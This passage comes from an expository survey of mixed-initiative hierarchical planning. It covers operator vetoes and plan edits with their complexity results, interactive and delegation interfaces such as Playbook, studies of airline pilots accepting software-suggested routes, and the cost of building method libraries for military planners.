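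The approach also doesn't handle indirect conflicts, in which policies recommend methods that are compatible at first but interfere with each other later. For example, one policy might send an agent north to survey a town while another commits it to a delivery in the south the same afternoon. Myers and Morley left this problem aside because such interference is generally difficult to detect in advance.

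## Vetoing or changing part of a plan

To give advice, operators must know in advance what they want, and often they don't. Behnke, Höller and colleagues (2016) argue in *Change the Plan* that people frequently think of new requirements only when they see a finished plan. An operator who then objects to a step could mean any of several things, and the planner may exactly follow an interpretation the operator didn't intend.

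### What a veto covers

In this version of the hotel example, there are five hours of daylight, a working drone, a free escort unit and calm weather, but no guard teams for the pickup sites. The planner proposes the convoy with a drone survey. The operator objects to the step "post guards at the bridge" because a nearby militia has threatened to treat armed soldiers on the bridge as an attack. The foot patrol, the other way to secure the route, also ends with soldiers waiting at the bridge until the convoy has crossed.

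The operator can reject this step in this plan, ban the method that contains it, or ban the outcome that makes the step dangerous.

| Veto | New plan | Armed soldiers on the bridge? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't post guards at the bridge in this plan | Convoy with foot patrol | Yes |
| Never use the drone survey | Convoy with foot patrol | Yes |
| Never have armed soldiers on the bridge | Helicopter lift | No |

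The planner can't just delete the rejected step, because no method secures a route with a drone but no guards. It switches to the other method. Banning the drone survey leads to the same plan here. The two vetoes would differ if the operation also included a supply run along the same road the next morning, because the planner could still use a drone survey for that run if the operator had only rejected the step.

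Neither veto keeps soldiers off the bridge, because the foot patrol has the same effect as the method it replaces. The operator could ban the foot patrol too, and would then get the helicopter lift. But bans on methods cover only the methods the operator thought to ban. If someone later adds a motorcycle escort that clears the road ahead, the planner can use it.

To enforce a ban on the outcome, the planner must track whether that outcome has occurred. One way is to start with the fact "no soldiers have been on the bridge", have every action that puts soldiers there delete the fact, and check at the end of the plan that the fact still holds. Behnke and colleagues use a similar method to make a plan include the steps of a sketch. Each sketched step adds a fact, and a final action requires all of these facts.

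An outcome ban can also exclude more than the operator intended. The convoy's escort unit is armed and has to cross the bridge, so the ban rules out the convoy no matter how the route is secured. An operator who objected only to soldiers standing guard would have to specify that. Like advice, the ban depends on what the library's authors recorded, in this case where the foot patrol waits.

Every veto also shrinks the set of possible plans. Without any veto, the library allows three plans in this situation: the convoy with either way of securing the route, and the helicopter lift. Banning the drone survey leaves two, and banning soldiers on the bridge leaves one. If the wind then picks up, no plan is left, and it is most useful for the planner to show the nogood, which consists of the ban, the wind and the missing guard teams.

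A veto low in the tree can also remove a method at the top. For example, when only two hours of daylight were left, the ban on drones ruled out the convoy.

### Requests to change a finished plan

Behnke and colleagues studied how hard it is for a computer to answer such requests. They started from a list that the planning researcher Smith had drawn up from experience with MAPGEN, and restated it for hierarchical planners. At the time, they knew of no hierarchical planner that could handle these requests.

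Behnke and colleagues require a new plan to be executable and to be one that the library's methods could have produced. A hierarchical planner usually has a task to perform and no separate goal state, so without the second requirement any executable sequence of actions would count as a solution, including one that leaves the evacuees in the hotel. Methods can also express rules that preconditions cannot, such as that every plan must contain as many of one action as of another.

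PASSAT instead treats templates as guidelines that the operator can override. This affects how hard an edit is to handle, because much of the difficulty comes from checking the new plan against the library.

The results fall into three classes:

- For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known algorithm finds an answer quickly in every case.
- NEXPTIME-complete problems are harder. They provably have no quick algorithm, and even checking a proposed answer can take exponentially long.
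- For semi-decidable problems, a program that goes through all possible plans will eventually find a suitable one if it exists. If none exists, the program may run forever.

| Request | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Put one step before another and change nothing else | Have a rover photograph its surroundings before it takes a sample | NP-complete |
| The same, but other steps may also change order | | NP-complete |
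| The same, with at most *k* changes to steps and orderings | | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Find any plan with two given actions in that order | | Semi-decidable |
| Add a step | Include a chemical analysis of the sample | NP-complete |
| Remove a step | Don't drive, because the wheels would throw dust on the rock | NP-complete |
| Replace a step | Use the infra-red camera instead of the ordinary one | NP-complete |
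| Don't rely on one effect of an action | Ignore a reading from a contaminated sensor | NP-complete |
| Include given tasks, as in a plan sketch | | Semi-decidable, or NEXPTIME-complete if no task can lead back to itself |
| Leave out given actions | | Semi-decidable |

The requests to add, remove or replace a step are in their strictest form, where the rest of the plan must stay the same. Behnke and colleagues' conference slides give the same pattern for these requests, for ordering and for ignoring an effect: NP if nothing else may change, NEXPTIME with up to *k* further changes, and undecidable if anything may change. The paper proves this in full only for ordering. In a classical planner, which has no methods, adding, removing or replacing a single step is easy because the software can make the change and test whether the plan still runs.

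The request to ignore an effect is easy to confuse with a ban on an outcome. Suppose a rover has two chemical kits. One measures properties A and B of a rock and the other measures A and C, so a plan that needs all three properties uses both. A scientist suspects the first kit's sensor for A is dirty and asks whether the same plan still works if only the second kit's reading of A counts. The rover still uses the first kit and records the doubtful reading.

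Banning an action outright is simple, because the planner can delete it from the library. Finding out whether any plan remains is harder, because that means solving the planning problem again without the action.

### Why a small edit can cost as much as a new plan

Suppose a plan has two steps, "notify the embassy" and then "notify the hotel", and the operator wants to swap them. The library has only one method that notifies the hotel first, and that method also includes the evacuation. The swap is possible only if the evacuation can be planned, so the planner has to search for an evacuation plan to check whether the two steps can be swapped.

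Behnke and colleagues prove their NEXPTIME result with this construction. They replace the evacuation with any planning problem in which no task can lead back to itself. The edit is as hard as that problem because the solution may consist almost entirely of new steps. The limit *k* must then be large enough to allow them all.

If nothing else in the plan may change, the planner doesn't need to find new steps, but it still has to check whether the library allows the edited plan. When the operator adds a second weapons inspection, the old task tree no longer accounts for every step. Some other set of methods might produce exactly the new list of steps, even if it shares nothing with the old tree, so the planner may have to reconsider every choice of method.

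Reordering can be hard for another reason. Hierarchical plans often leave some steps unordered, and under the usual definition such a plan is valid if at least one order of the steps is executable. An added ordering constraint may exclude the only order that worked, so the planner has to look for another. Behnke and colleagues note that a reordering request would be easy to handle if a valid plan had to work in every order it allows.

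They recommend changing as few orderings as possible, so that the operator can follow what happened, and making larger changes only with a warning. MAPGEN's constrained moves kept the new schedule close to the old one for the same reason.

### Checking a plan against the library

Plan verification is the problem of deciding whether a library could have produced a given plan. It is NP-complete in general, even if actions have no preconditions and methods leave all their subtasks unordered. Each method then contributes a bundle of actions, and the question is whether some choice of bundles adds up exactly to the plan. For example, a plan may contain twelve drives, five inspections and seven radio calls, while the methods contribute these in different mixtures. Choosing a bundle with two drives and an inspection affects which other bundles still fit.

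Lin and Bercher (2023), in *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?*, show that the problem can remain hard even when the operator supplies the whole task tree, because the actions in the plan must still be matched with places in the tree.

Suppose that the evacuation includes two flights to the embassy, one of which carries a doctor. A clinic has to open at some point after the doctor's flight. The plan lists:

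1. Fly a group to the embassy.
2. Open the clinic.
3. Fly a group to the embassy.

The plan is valid only if the first flight is the doctor's, but both flights have the same name. There are only two ways to match them here, but with ten flights there are 10! = 3,628,800, and the ordering rules may exclude all but a few.

Verification is much easier if every method puts its subtasks in a fixed sequence, because methods then work like rules of grammar. "Board the evacuees" consists of "inspect" followed by "seat", much as a simple sentence consists of a subject followed by a predicate. Checking a plan is then like parsing a sentence, which computers do quickly.

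All the methods in the hotel library list their subtasks in order. To test whether the operator can remove a step, the software can parse the shortened plan and simulate it. To test whether a step can be added, it can run the same check with the step at each possible position in the plan. So several requests that are NP-complete in general are easy for a library of this kind.

### When the library is wrong

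Sometimes the operator's plan is right and the library should have allowed it. Lin and Bercher showed that repairing the library's methods is usually NP-complete, but tractable if each named method breaks down a different task.

The convoy with the drone survey has six actions. Suppose that the operator insists on a slightly different plan:

| Library's plan | Operator's plan |
|---|---|
| Fly a drone along the road | Fly a drone along the road |
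| Post guards at the bridge | |
| Send buses and escort to the hotel | Send buses and escort to the hotel |
| Inspect each evacuee for weapons | Inspect each evacuee for weapons |
| | Check passports |
| Seat the evacuees on the buses | Seat the evacuees on the buses |
| Drive the convoy to the embassy | Drive the convoy to the embassy |

Two changes are enough: removing the guards from the drone survey and adding a passport check to the boarding method. The tree uses each of its three methods (gathering the evacuees, securing the route and boarding) only once, so changing one doesn't affect the rest of the plan. Finding the fewest changes is then the same problem as finding the fewest insertions and deletions that turn one string of letters into another, which has fast algorithms.

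Now suppose the convoy also collects people from a consulate, using the same boarding method, and the operator wants passport checks only at the hotel. Adding the check to the method adds it in both places. When many tasks share methods, a change that fixes one part of the plan may break another, and the computer has to look for a combination of changes that works everywhere. This is the main difficulty when the operator has already named the methods.

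The operator's plan may also follow the methods but fail because a precondition doesn't hold. Lin and Bercher studied this case separately, asking for the fewest changes to the actions themselves:

| Permitted changes | Finding the fewest |
|---|---|
| Drop preconditions | Tractable |
| Stop actions from undoing facts that later actions need | Tractable |
| Either of these | Tractable |
| Add effects, with or without the other changes | NP-complete |

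Adding effects is harder because one new effect can fix several later failures, so the computer has to choose a small set of additions that together fix them all.

An easy repair may be unsafe. If the operator insists on driving when the road is listed as closed, the smallest change may be to delete the rule that driving needs an open road. This would affect every later plan, including plans by people who never agreed to the deletion. By contrast, an override in PASSAT applies to one situation.

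The method in Lin and Bercher's 2023 paper lets people guard against some unwanted repairs by listing plans that the library should allow and plans that it should not. An operator who wants passport checks could also list a convoy without a weapons inspection as a plan that must stay forbidden. Finding repairs that satisfy both lists is at least NP-hard and may be harder, because confirming that a plan is forbidden means ruling out every way of deriving it. The paper covers changes to methods but not to the preconditions of actions.

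It also separates the reasons why repairing methods is hard. The computer may have to find the task tree, match it to the plan, and decide which method should receive a missing action. If people supply the tree and the matching, removing actions or ordering rules becomes easy, but adding actions stays NP-complete. Lin and Bercher suggest using general solvers for logical constraints, possibly only for adding actions.

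### Correcting the plan instead

Researchers have also looked at how to repair a plan without changing the library. In 2021, Barták, a computer scientist at Charles University in Prague, and three colleagues studied correcting plans by deleting actions. He gave an invited talk on plan correction more broadly at a workshop on hierarchical planning in November 2025. According to the abstract (ICAPS, 2025), a conventional validator only reports that a plan is invalid, while a corrector suggests actions to insert or delete. Barták presents correction as a general technique that also covers plan repair, recognizing what someone is trying to do, and planning itself, and he proposes extending it to the planner's model so that an agent could maintain its own methods.

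Correction is useful when the operator has made a mistake, such as leaving out the weapons inspection while rearranging the boarding, but less useful when the edit was deliberate. If an operator removes the guards from the bridge and adds the embassy's launch, the obvious correction undoes both decisions by putting the guards back and deleting the launch. The operator therefore needs a way to mark steps that the corrector must not change. Even then, the corrector may find no solution, in which case someone has to decide whether to change the library.

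### Planners that involve the user earlier

A research group at Ulm University that included Behnke built interactive planners that reduce the need to edit finished plans. In one, the user and the software design a fitness programme together. Nothdurft, Behnke and colleagues (2015) object in *The Interplay of User-Centered Dialog Systems and AI Planning* that earlier systems, including MAPGEN and PASSAT, show people only complete plans, so users have to understand a complicated solution all at once before they can criticize it. However, PASSAT's operators did work on unfinished plans.

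The user starts with an objective, such as training the abdominal muscles. The planner breaks it down into workouts and then exercises, and the user chooses among the options along the way. The user can reject a workout before the planner has filled in its exercises, so little work is lost. Users can also set limits that apply throughout, such as showing only exercises that don't need a gym. The planner makes the choices that the designers consider unimportant to the user.

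Behnke, Nielsen and colleagues, in *To Plan for the User Is to Plan With the User*, describe changes to the search that make it easier to follow. Efficient planners usually jump between unrelated partial plans, depending on which looks most promising. This can make users feel that their choices hardly matter. The Ulm planner instead keeps refining one plan until it is complete or fails. If the user has no preference, it can choose the option it estimates is closest to a solution.

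This order resembles how people planned in an experiment the chapter cites, where they dealt with goals one at a time. But the chapter also cites later research suggesting that people do this mainly when they know the domain well, and Allen and Ferguson found no simple order in how people choose subproblems. A fixed order probably suits some users better than others.

A planner that refines a single plan may also have to undo the user's choices. In the hotel example, an operator who picked the convoy could learn only later that nothing could secure the route. The Ulm planner searches ahead while the user reads the options. If it finds that the convoy cannot lead to a complete plan, it can withdraw the option before the user picks it.

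The designers worried that users would be irritated if an option vanished without explanation, so the dialogue software has to tell them what happened. Users also get a notice if the planner reverses one of their earlier decisions, which still happens sometimes because the search ahead can't always finish in time.

The way the group represents plans makes explanations easier in these systems. In the Ulm planner PANDA, described in *User-Centered Planning* by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, abstract tasks have preconditions and effects, as actions do. The plan records which task provides each fact that another task needs, so the planner can explain that the convoy depends on "secure the route" even before that task has any details. A shorter version by Bercher and colleagues gives two forms of explanation: a step is there because another step needs its result, or because it belongs to a larger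 task.

PANDA can also be set to insert tasks that no method contains. An operator who wants a passport check can then have one without anybody rewriting the boarding method. The library's authors can write less complete methods, but the planner has more work to do. Inserted steps also don't have to follow rules that the library expresses only through the contents of its methods, such as a ban on stopping between the hotel and the embassy.

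The group also built an assistant that helps people connect the parts of a home theatre. It presents the steps one at a time, and if a step fails, it makes a new plan that accounts for the failure.

### Worst cases and ordinary plans

The complexity results describe the worst possible libraries and requests. Three features of ordinary plans make them less alarming.

The semi-decidable results depend on libraries in which a task can lead back to itself, as in the method for moving a stack of containers. The hotel library has no such tasks, so it allows only a finite number of plans, and the planner can eventually establish if none of them works. Even with recursive methods, the software can stop searching after a set time, as Behnke and colleagues recommend.

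Many libraries also use fixed sequences of subtasks. According to Lin and Bercher, most of the test problems in the 2020 international competition for hierarchical planners used them. When the sequences are fixed, an edited plan can be checked by parsing it.

Finally, people usually ask for small changes. Behnke and colleagues point out that their NEXPTIME result comes mainly from the number of changes allowed, *k*, and suggest that a limit of about ten might cause no trouble in practice. They present this as an argument that needs further study and report no measurements.

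A rough calculation shows that ten may be optimistic. Take a plan of 20 steps in a fixed sequence and a library of 50 actions. One change can remove any of the 20 steps or insert any of the 50 actions in any of 21 positions, which gives 20 + 50 × 21 = 1,070 possibilities. If the software simply tried every combination at 1,000 plans per second, the search would take roughly:

| Changes | Plans to check | Time |
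|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,070 | 1 second |
| 2 | 570,000 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 200 million | More than 2 days |
| 10 | More than 10²³ | Not feasible |

Real planners would do much better, because the methods rule out most combinations without a separate check. Still, the table suggests why an operator might get an immediate answer when removing one step but no answer when the removal requires several other steps to change.

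"No plan found" can mean two things. The library may allow no plan that respects the veto, in which case the operator has to give up the veto or change the library. Or the planner may have run out of time, as happened when MAPGEN rejected activities that might have fitted. An operator who cannot tell these apart may give up a veto that some plan could have satisfied.

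## How much people delegate and how offered plans sway them

Most of the planners described so far rely on the operator to notice what the software gets wrong. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical safeguard for situations that designers fail to anticipate. This works only if people keep using their own judgement when they choose how to reach a goal. A person who sees a finished plan, or a ranked list like HICAP's, may instead accept the first option. Experiments with airline pilots and with people supervising robots provide evidence on both possibilities.

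### Calling a play

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes Playbook, an interface for uncrewed military vehicles modeled on the way a sports coach calls a play by name and lets the players work out the details. A play is a named task together with its stored methods. The operator names the play, specifies as much of it as they want, and leaves the rest to a planner.

A prototype for planning missions with uncrewed combat aircraft works like this:

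1. The operator picks one of three mission types, such as "Airfield Denial", which aims to stop an enemy from using an airfield.
2. The software already knows that this mission needs a flight in, an attack and a flight out. The operator supplies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, usually on a map.
3. The operator can now press "Finish Plan" and let the planner do everything else. Alternatively, they can open a subtask such as the flight in, choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, and carry on down to individual actions.
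4. If the planner cannot complete the plan, for example because the target is too far away for the fuel on board, it reports this.

An operator can plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, enough to choose the mission type and its four points. Unlike an operator who writes a plan sketch, a Playbook operator starts at the top of the hierarchy, so the planner doesn't have to infer the goal. But an operator who thinks of a detail first has to find the play that contains it. Operators couldn't define new plays in the prototype, although Miller wanted to allow this.

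"Delegating more" can mean several things. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, separates three, with the example of an assistant who arranges a business trip:

| What increases | Less delegation | More delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the task | "Book me a flight, non-stop if you can, with a car and a hotel" | "Get me to LAX on Monday" |
| Authority | The assistant asks for approval of each decision | The assistant hands over a complete itinerary with tickets |
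| Resources | The assistant may spend $100 without asking | The assistant may spend $5,000 without asking |

Miller distinguishes seven degrees of authority. With full authority, the subordinate acts without reporting back. The next four are acting and reporting, acting unless the supervisor steps in, waiting for approval, and only recommending. At the sixth, the supervisor makes the plan and the subordinate may only criticize it. At the seventh, the supervisor delegates nothing. Each subtask can have its own degree. In a mission to photograph a target, the software might need approval for its choice of aircraft but have full authority over the route.

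The Playbook prototypes mostly varied only the breadth of the task the operator delegated. The planner could develop any plan within the operator's limits, and then submitted it for approval. An operator who delegates a broader task therefore makes fewer of the decisions in the plan and has a larger plan to approve at once.

### Capture the flag with eight robots

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple form of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game. Participants supervised up to eight robots that tried to capture the flag of an equally large opposing team. Participants could call automated plays or steer robots manually by setting waypoints.

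| Experiment | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use of the delegation interface against an opponent that unpredictably attacked or defended | Missions succeeded more often and took less time with the interface |
| 2 | Whether participants could combine plays with manual control | They performed best with both, but reported a slightly higher workload |
| 3 | Eight interfaces, which differed in how high-level the commands were and whether a play could go to one robot or several | Flexible interfaces led to better performance with four robots, but not with eight |

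The second experiment is the most relevant to hierarchical planning because it suggests that people can use the freedom to move between broad and detailed instructions. The third shows a limit to this. A plausible reason is that deciding how to delegate takes attention, and participants with eight robots had little left.

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, list the potential benefits of flexible interaction as better awareness of the situation, more accurate use of automation, a more balanced workload, greater acceptance and better performance. The RoboFlag results support the claim about performance, at least for small teams. It is less clear that they apply to planning an evacuation, because a player can see within the game whether a play is working, while an operator may approve a plan hours before anyone carries it out.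 Perceptronics Solutions (2007), a company working on similar interfaces, also noted that there was little empirical research on people supervising uncrewed vehicles.

### Helicopter crews with a mission planner

*Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* (Strenzke, 2019) describes a mixed-initiative planner for military helicopter crews who also direct uncrewed aircraft. It uses classical planning, so its users do not choose among stored methods. Strenzke argues that designers can hardly know in advance whether a person or a computer will be better at a particular subproblem, so either should be able to change the plan or start a task.

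Eight German Army aviators flew full simulated missions with and without the planner's support. Eight people are too few for firm statistics, so Strenzke relies mainly on their systematically collected opinions. The aviators found the planner's advice and solutions more useful than hindering, but people can find advice useful and still fail to notice when it is bad. Testing whether they notice requires deliberately giving them bad advice.

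### Three ways to reroute a flight

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, did this with thirty airline pilots. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each pilot had to find a way around bad weather during a flight. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the software:

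| Version | What the pilot does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | Draws a route from waypoint to waypoint | Works out altitudes, fuel and arrival time |
| Search | Sets limits on turbulence and rain, or sketches | Also finds the shortest route within those limits, on request |
| Suggestion | Accepts or rejects a route, searches or sketches | Also proposes a route, without being asked, that avoids all forecast turbulence and rain |

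Sketching here resembles a plan sketch, and the limits resemble advice. The software has no library of methods, but the pilot's main decision, which side of a storm to take, is like choosing between a road convoy and a helicopter lift because it determines most of what follows.

After about an hour and a half of training, every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. The table shows how many pilots in each group of ten made a particular choice.

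| Case | Choice | Sketching | Search | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to the Chicago area | The software's route, north of the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | A slower route, south of the storm | 4 | 1 at most | 0 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The software's poor route, to the east | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | The quicker route, north of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

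In the first case, six of the ten sketching pilots flew further north than the software's route. Layton and colleagues attribute this to how the pilots built their routes. At one waypoint, a sketching pilot had to decide whether to stay north or turn towards the destination, and the map showed that turning would take the plane close to the storm. This led pilots to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots in the other two groups looked at the finished route on a national map and saw that it avoided the weather. All of these routes were reasonable, so the difference reflects what the pilots considered rather than any mistake.

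In the second case, the software helped. The storm looked smaller to the south, but a southern route had headwinds and a northern one had tailwinds. Four sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in this group had never looked at the winds. The software accounted for wind, and nearly everyone who could use its routes went north.

### How often pilots accepted a poor route

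The researchers chose the third case because the software would get it wrong. Thunderstorms covered a wide area, and the software treated the forecast as certain. When a pilot asked for no turbulence and no rain, it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily grow together. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, it proposed a safer route to the west. Operators who give a planner strict advice also risk getting a worse plan if the advice refers only to things in the planner's model.

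Four of the ten pilots in the suggestion group, who saw the eastern route at the start, accepted it, compared with three in the search group and one in the sketching group. Layton and colleagues give no significance test for these counts, and the groups are small. Five of the twenty pilots in the sketching and suggestion groups took the eastern route, and chance alone would put at least four of those five in the suggestion group about 15% of the time. The differences in the first two cases are statistically stronger. The fixed order of the cases may also have affected the result, because the software's routes had been good twice before the third case.

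Nine of the ten pilots in the suggestion group worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, so they did not trust the software blindly. Only five of the sketching pilots and three of the search pilots did so, though the suggestion group already had one route on the screen, which may explain part of the gap. Several pilots in the suggestion group rejected a western route because its forecast included moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then fell back on the eastern route without asking how reliable its forecast was. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

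Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow a label. The pilots did compare routes, but they rejected one for a single flaw and kept the offered one because it was already there. This suggests a weakness in systems that offer a plan before the person has begun, since people may keep that plan by default once they find a fault in each alternative.

Sketching also caused problems. The one sketching pilot who took the eastern route chose the safest-looking next waypoint each time, so he never compared east with west as a whole. Another flew east around all the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Choosing one leg at a time had made pilots more careful in the first case, but here it made them overlook the most important decision. An operator who picks a method for each small task could lose sight of the overall plan in the same way.

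In the fourth case, no route was clearly right. The northern route was about three minutes quicker and used 2% less fuel, but the storm was moving slowly towards it. Ten of the thirty pilots went south for safety, and the software's design made no clear difference. Layton and colleagues argue that when people weigh risk differently, they need tools for building their own alternatives, even if the software has a suggestion. This case is perhaps the best argument for letting operators choose how to pursue a goal, because more computing would not have settled which pilots were right.

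### Judgement or acceptance

These results partly support both views of what operators do. The sketching pilots thought harder about uncertainty in the first case and were least likely to take the poor route in the third. But they also made the worst choice for fuel, and four of them missed the better side of the storm in the second case. Asking for a route instead of receiving one unprompted did little to protect pilots. In the third case, only one of the ten pilots in the search group looked at the winds, compared with five in each of the other groups, although the groups did not differ statistically significantly in what they looked at.

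The timing of a recommendation seems to matter. Smith and colleagues report on the same three designs with 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. They conclude that a recommendation that arrives early in a person's own evaluation can influence how that person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. If so, operators might do better to form a view before seeing the planner's proposal.

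Experience at Alaska Airlines is compatible with this. According to Aerospace America, dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions from a program called Flyways in a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. Flyways alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route, so they already have something to compare a suggestion with. The low acceptance rate doesn't show that they judged well, since some rejected suggestions may have been better than their own routes. MAPGEN's operators, who rarely let the software plan the whole day, also had a reason to resist finished plans, because they had to defend them at a meeting.

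One way to get the timing right is to have the person plan and the software only comment. RADAR, which Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues built for commanders fighting a fire (*Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning*, 2016), does this with landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point. In the hotel example, every plan in the library needs either buses or a helicopter, so if both are unavailable, the software can warn the operator before there is any plan to check. In its demonstration, RADAR alerts the commander that a small fire needs either big or small fire engines.

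Vadlamudi and colleagues surveyed seven people about the system. Six felt in control of the planning, and six preferred getting early alerts over replanning after a failure. Four wanted a problem to block the plan from going out, and three wanted only a warning. The survey did not measure whether anyone planned better. Alerts only help with problems that the software's model includes, so RADAR could not have warned the pilots about the eastern storms if it had treated the forecast as certain.

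Another remedy is to offer several alternatives that differ in kind. Layton and colleagues propose showing the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They caution that people may fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. The same risk applies to method libraries. If the list contains the convoy, the helicopter lift and the pickup sites, the operator can compare meaningfully different options but may never think of the embassy's boat.

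HICAP's list resembles this proposal but also ranks the methods. The flight study did not test a ranked list, and HICAP's own experiments used a researcher or a program as the operator, so neither settles whether operators would compare the entries or take the top one. Zhang et al. (2024) write in *Beyond Recommendations* that many AI systems still offer complete recommendations and ignore the rest of the decision process, and that alternatives are rare.

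### Whether people plan from the top down

A method library best suits a person who plans by dividing a broad task into smaller ones. Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues (2017), in *Help me make a dinner!*, review psychological research on whether people do this. They report that people solving abstract, well-defined puzzles tend to plan from the top down in a fixed order. In realistic settings with unclear problems, people plan more opportunistically, working partly from the bottom up and leaving the order of many steps open.

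In these settings, people tend to start with a rough plan with their goals and a few key steps. They adapt it as they imagine how it would go, and again when something changes during execution. One reason is that people can hold only a few items in mind, about seven according to classic studies and only four according to others, so they use shortcuts instead of working through every option.

One of these shortcuts may help explain the pilots' behaviour. A physician who has a diagnosis in mind tends to consider only explanations of a new symptom that fit that diagnosis. This saves effort but can lead the physician to miss a better diagnosis. An early suggestion from a planner could similarly give the operator a starting point that shapes how they interpret everything afterwards.

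If people plan by starting with whichever steps come to mind, plan sketches suit them better than having to make choices in strict order from the top of the tree, because a sketch can begin with any of those steps. Advice given in advance suits them less well, partly because a preference can stop mattering as the plan changes.

Behnke and colleagues illustrate this with a cook who plans a three-course meal and rejects a cream sauce. The planner could replace it with the most similar sauce, which keeps the plan familiar, or choose the simplest plan, which might mean buying an ingredient ready-made. If the planner asks the cook about sauces and a later change turns that course into a soup, the cook may be irritated at having answered a question that no longer matters.

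The review also cites evidence that similarly skilled experts with different backgrounds reach somewhat different solutions, which adds to the doubts about asking everyone questions in the same fixed order.

### Whether people understand a hierarchy

Even an operator who likes to plan from the top down needs to know what each abstract task leads to. Abstract tasks usually have no preconditions or effects of their own, but software can infer some from the actions they break down into. In *Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains*, Olz, Wierzba and colleagues tested whether stating the inferred preconditions and effects explicitly helps people.

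Let E(c) be all the states in which someone could carry out task c successfully by some choice of methods. The preconditions of c are the facts that hold in all of these starting states:

prec(c) = ⋂ { s : s ∈ E(c) }

Let Rₛ(c) be the states in which the task can end if it starts in state s. The positive effects of c are the facts that hold in every possible end state, except those that already had to hold at the start:

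eff⁺(c) = ⋂ { s′ : s ∈ E(c), s′ ∈ Rₛ(c) } \ prec(c)

In the hotel example, both methods for "secure the route" put armed soldiers at the bridge, so "soldiers at the bridge" is an effect of the abstract task. "A drone has flown along the road" is not, because only the drone survey makes it true. An operator worried about the militia could see from the one shared effect that no way of securing the route would avoid the problem, without rejecting each method in turn. But working out these effects can be as hard as deciding whether a plan exists.

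Olz and colleagues recruited 200 people with programming skills through an online platform. After a short tutorial on hierarchical planning, participants saw abstract tasks that made a robot arm draw the letters L and U on a grid of nine positions, and marked which positions the arm would have visited by the end. Half of them also saw the inferred preconditions and effects of each abstract task.

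This half made a median of six mistakes, compared with eight for the others. The difference is statistically significant overall but not for any of the three questions alone. About two thirds of the participants reported trouble understanding or completing the task, and both groups rated its difficulty above 4.6 on average on a five-point scale.

The improvement is encouraging, but the six mistakes are more worrying. According to Olz and colleagues, the inferred effects directly gave the answers to the questions about the letter L, so many people who were shown these effects either did not use them or did not understand them. The researchers suspect that their tutorial was too short. The participants were also paid volunteers who had probably never seen a hierarchical plan, and moving between grid coordinates is more abstract than moving evacuees. A military planner already knows what boarding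 a convoy involves and might make far fewer mistakes with the hotel's task tree. But a military planner who knows what "secure the route" usually means may not check what the library's methods do.

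## Building the method library and getting the planners into use

An author has to write the methods before an operator can choose among them. For the hotel evacuation, the author would have to learn how officers move civilians, write the three methods for gathering them and the lower-level methods these use, list the facts each method depends on, and test whether the methods work together. Some of this work has to be redone when doctrine or equipment changes. Few mixed-initiative planners went into regular use, and the work of building the library is only one possible reason.

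### What goes into a library

SRI's System for Operations Crisis Action Planning (SOCAP), which used the hierarchical planner SIPE-2 to draft plans for military campaigns, gives an idea of the scale. Desimone reports in *SOCAP* that its library held 50 to 100 methods and actions, around 1,200 statements about the situation, and 200 to 250 classes and objects with 15 to 20 properties each. The properties, such as the capacities of ships and ports, therefore came to between 3,000 and 5,000 entries. With this library, SOCAP produced plans of 100 to 200 actions.

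A single method can also take a lot of work. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, describe CADET, a program that turns a commander's outline of a battle into a detailed plan. They found that the rules for breaking down activities were the most expensive part of its library to develop and maintain. For the activity of laying a minefield by artillery, the authors had to supply ways to work out:

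- how urgent the activity is;
- which smaller activities it needs, such as moving into range or fetching fuel and ammunition first;
- how long it takes;
- which unit does it, and how much of that unit;
- where the unit starts and ends, and by what route;
- how much ammunition it uses and what losses to expect.

Published figures for the time and money needed to build a method library are rare. Researchers at the University of Brighton spent twelve months eliciting, encoding and evaluating planning knowledge for the construction industry, a process that included meetings with experts and visits to building sites. According to Wikipedia's *Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool*, the US Army awarded CADET's developers $750,000 in 1997, but this paid for a whole prototype, not just its library.

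Whoever writes the methods has to understand the planner as well as the subject. Skidmore explains this in *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2*, an account from the Air Force laboratory that co-sponsored SOCAP. SIPE-2 can store the speed of a C-5 aircraft either as a fixed property or as a general fact about the world. The fixed property makes planning much faster, but only somebody experienced with SIPE-2 would know that. Subject experts may also disagree with each other. When the CADET team interviewed experienced military planners, some described tactical planning as more art than science and dismissed any attempt to automate part of it.

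### Changing a library after delivery

Most of the military planners who saw SOCAP asked how they could update its methods and write new ones. Desimone's team told them that this would take extensive software to check the new entries and test that they didn't disrupt the existing ones.

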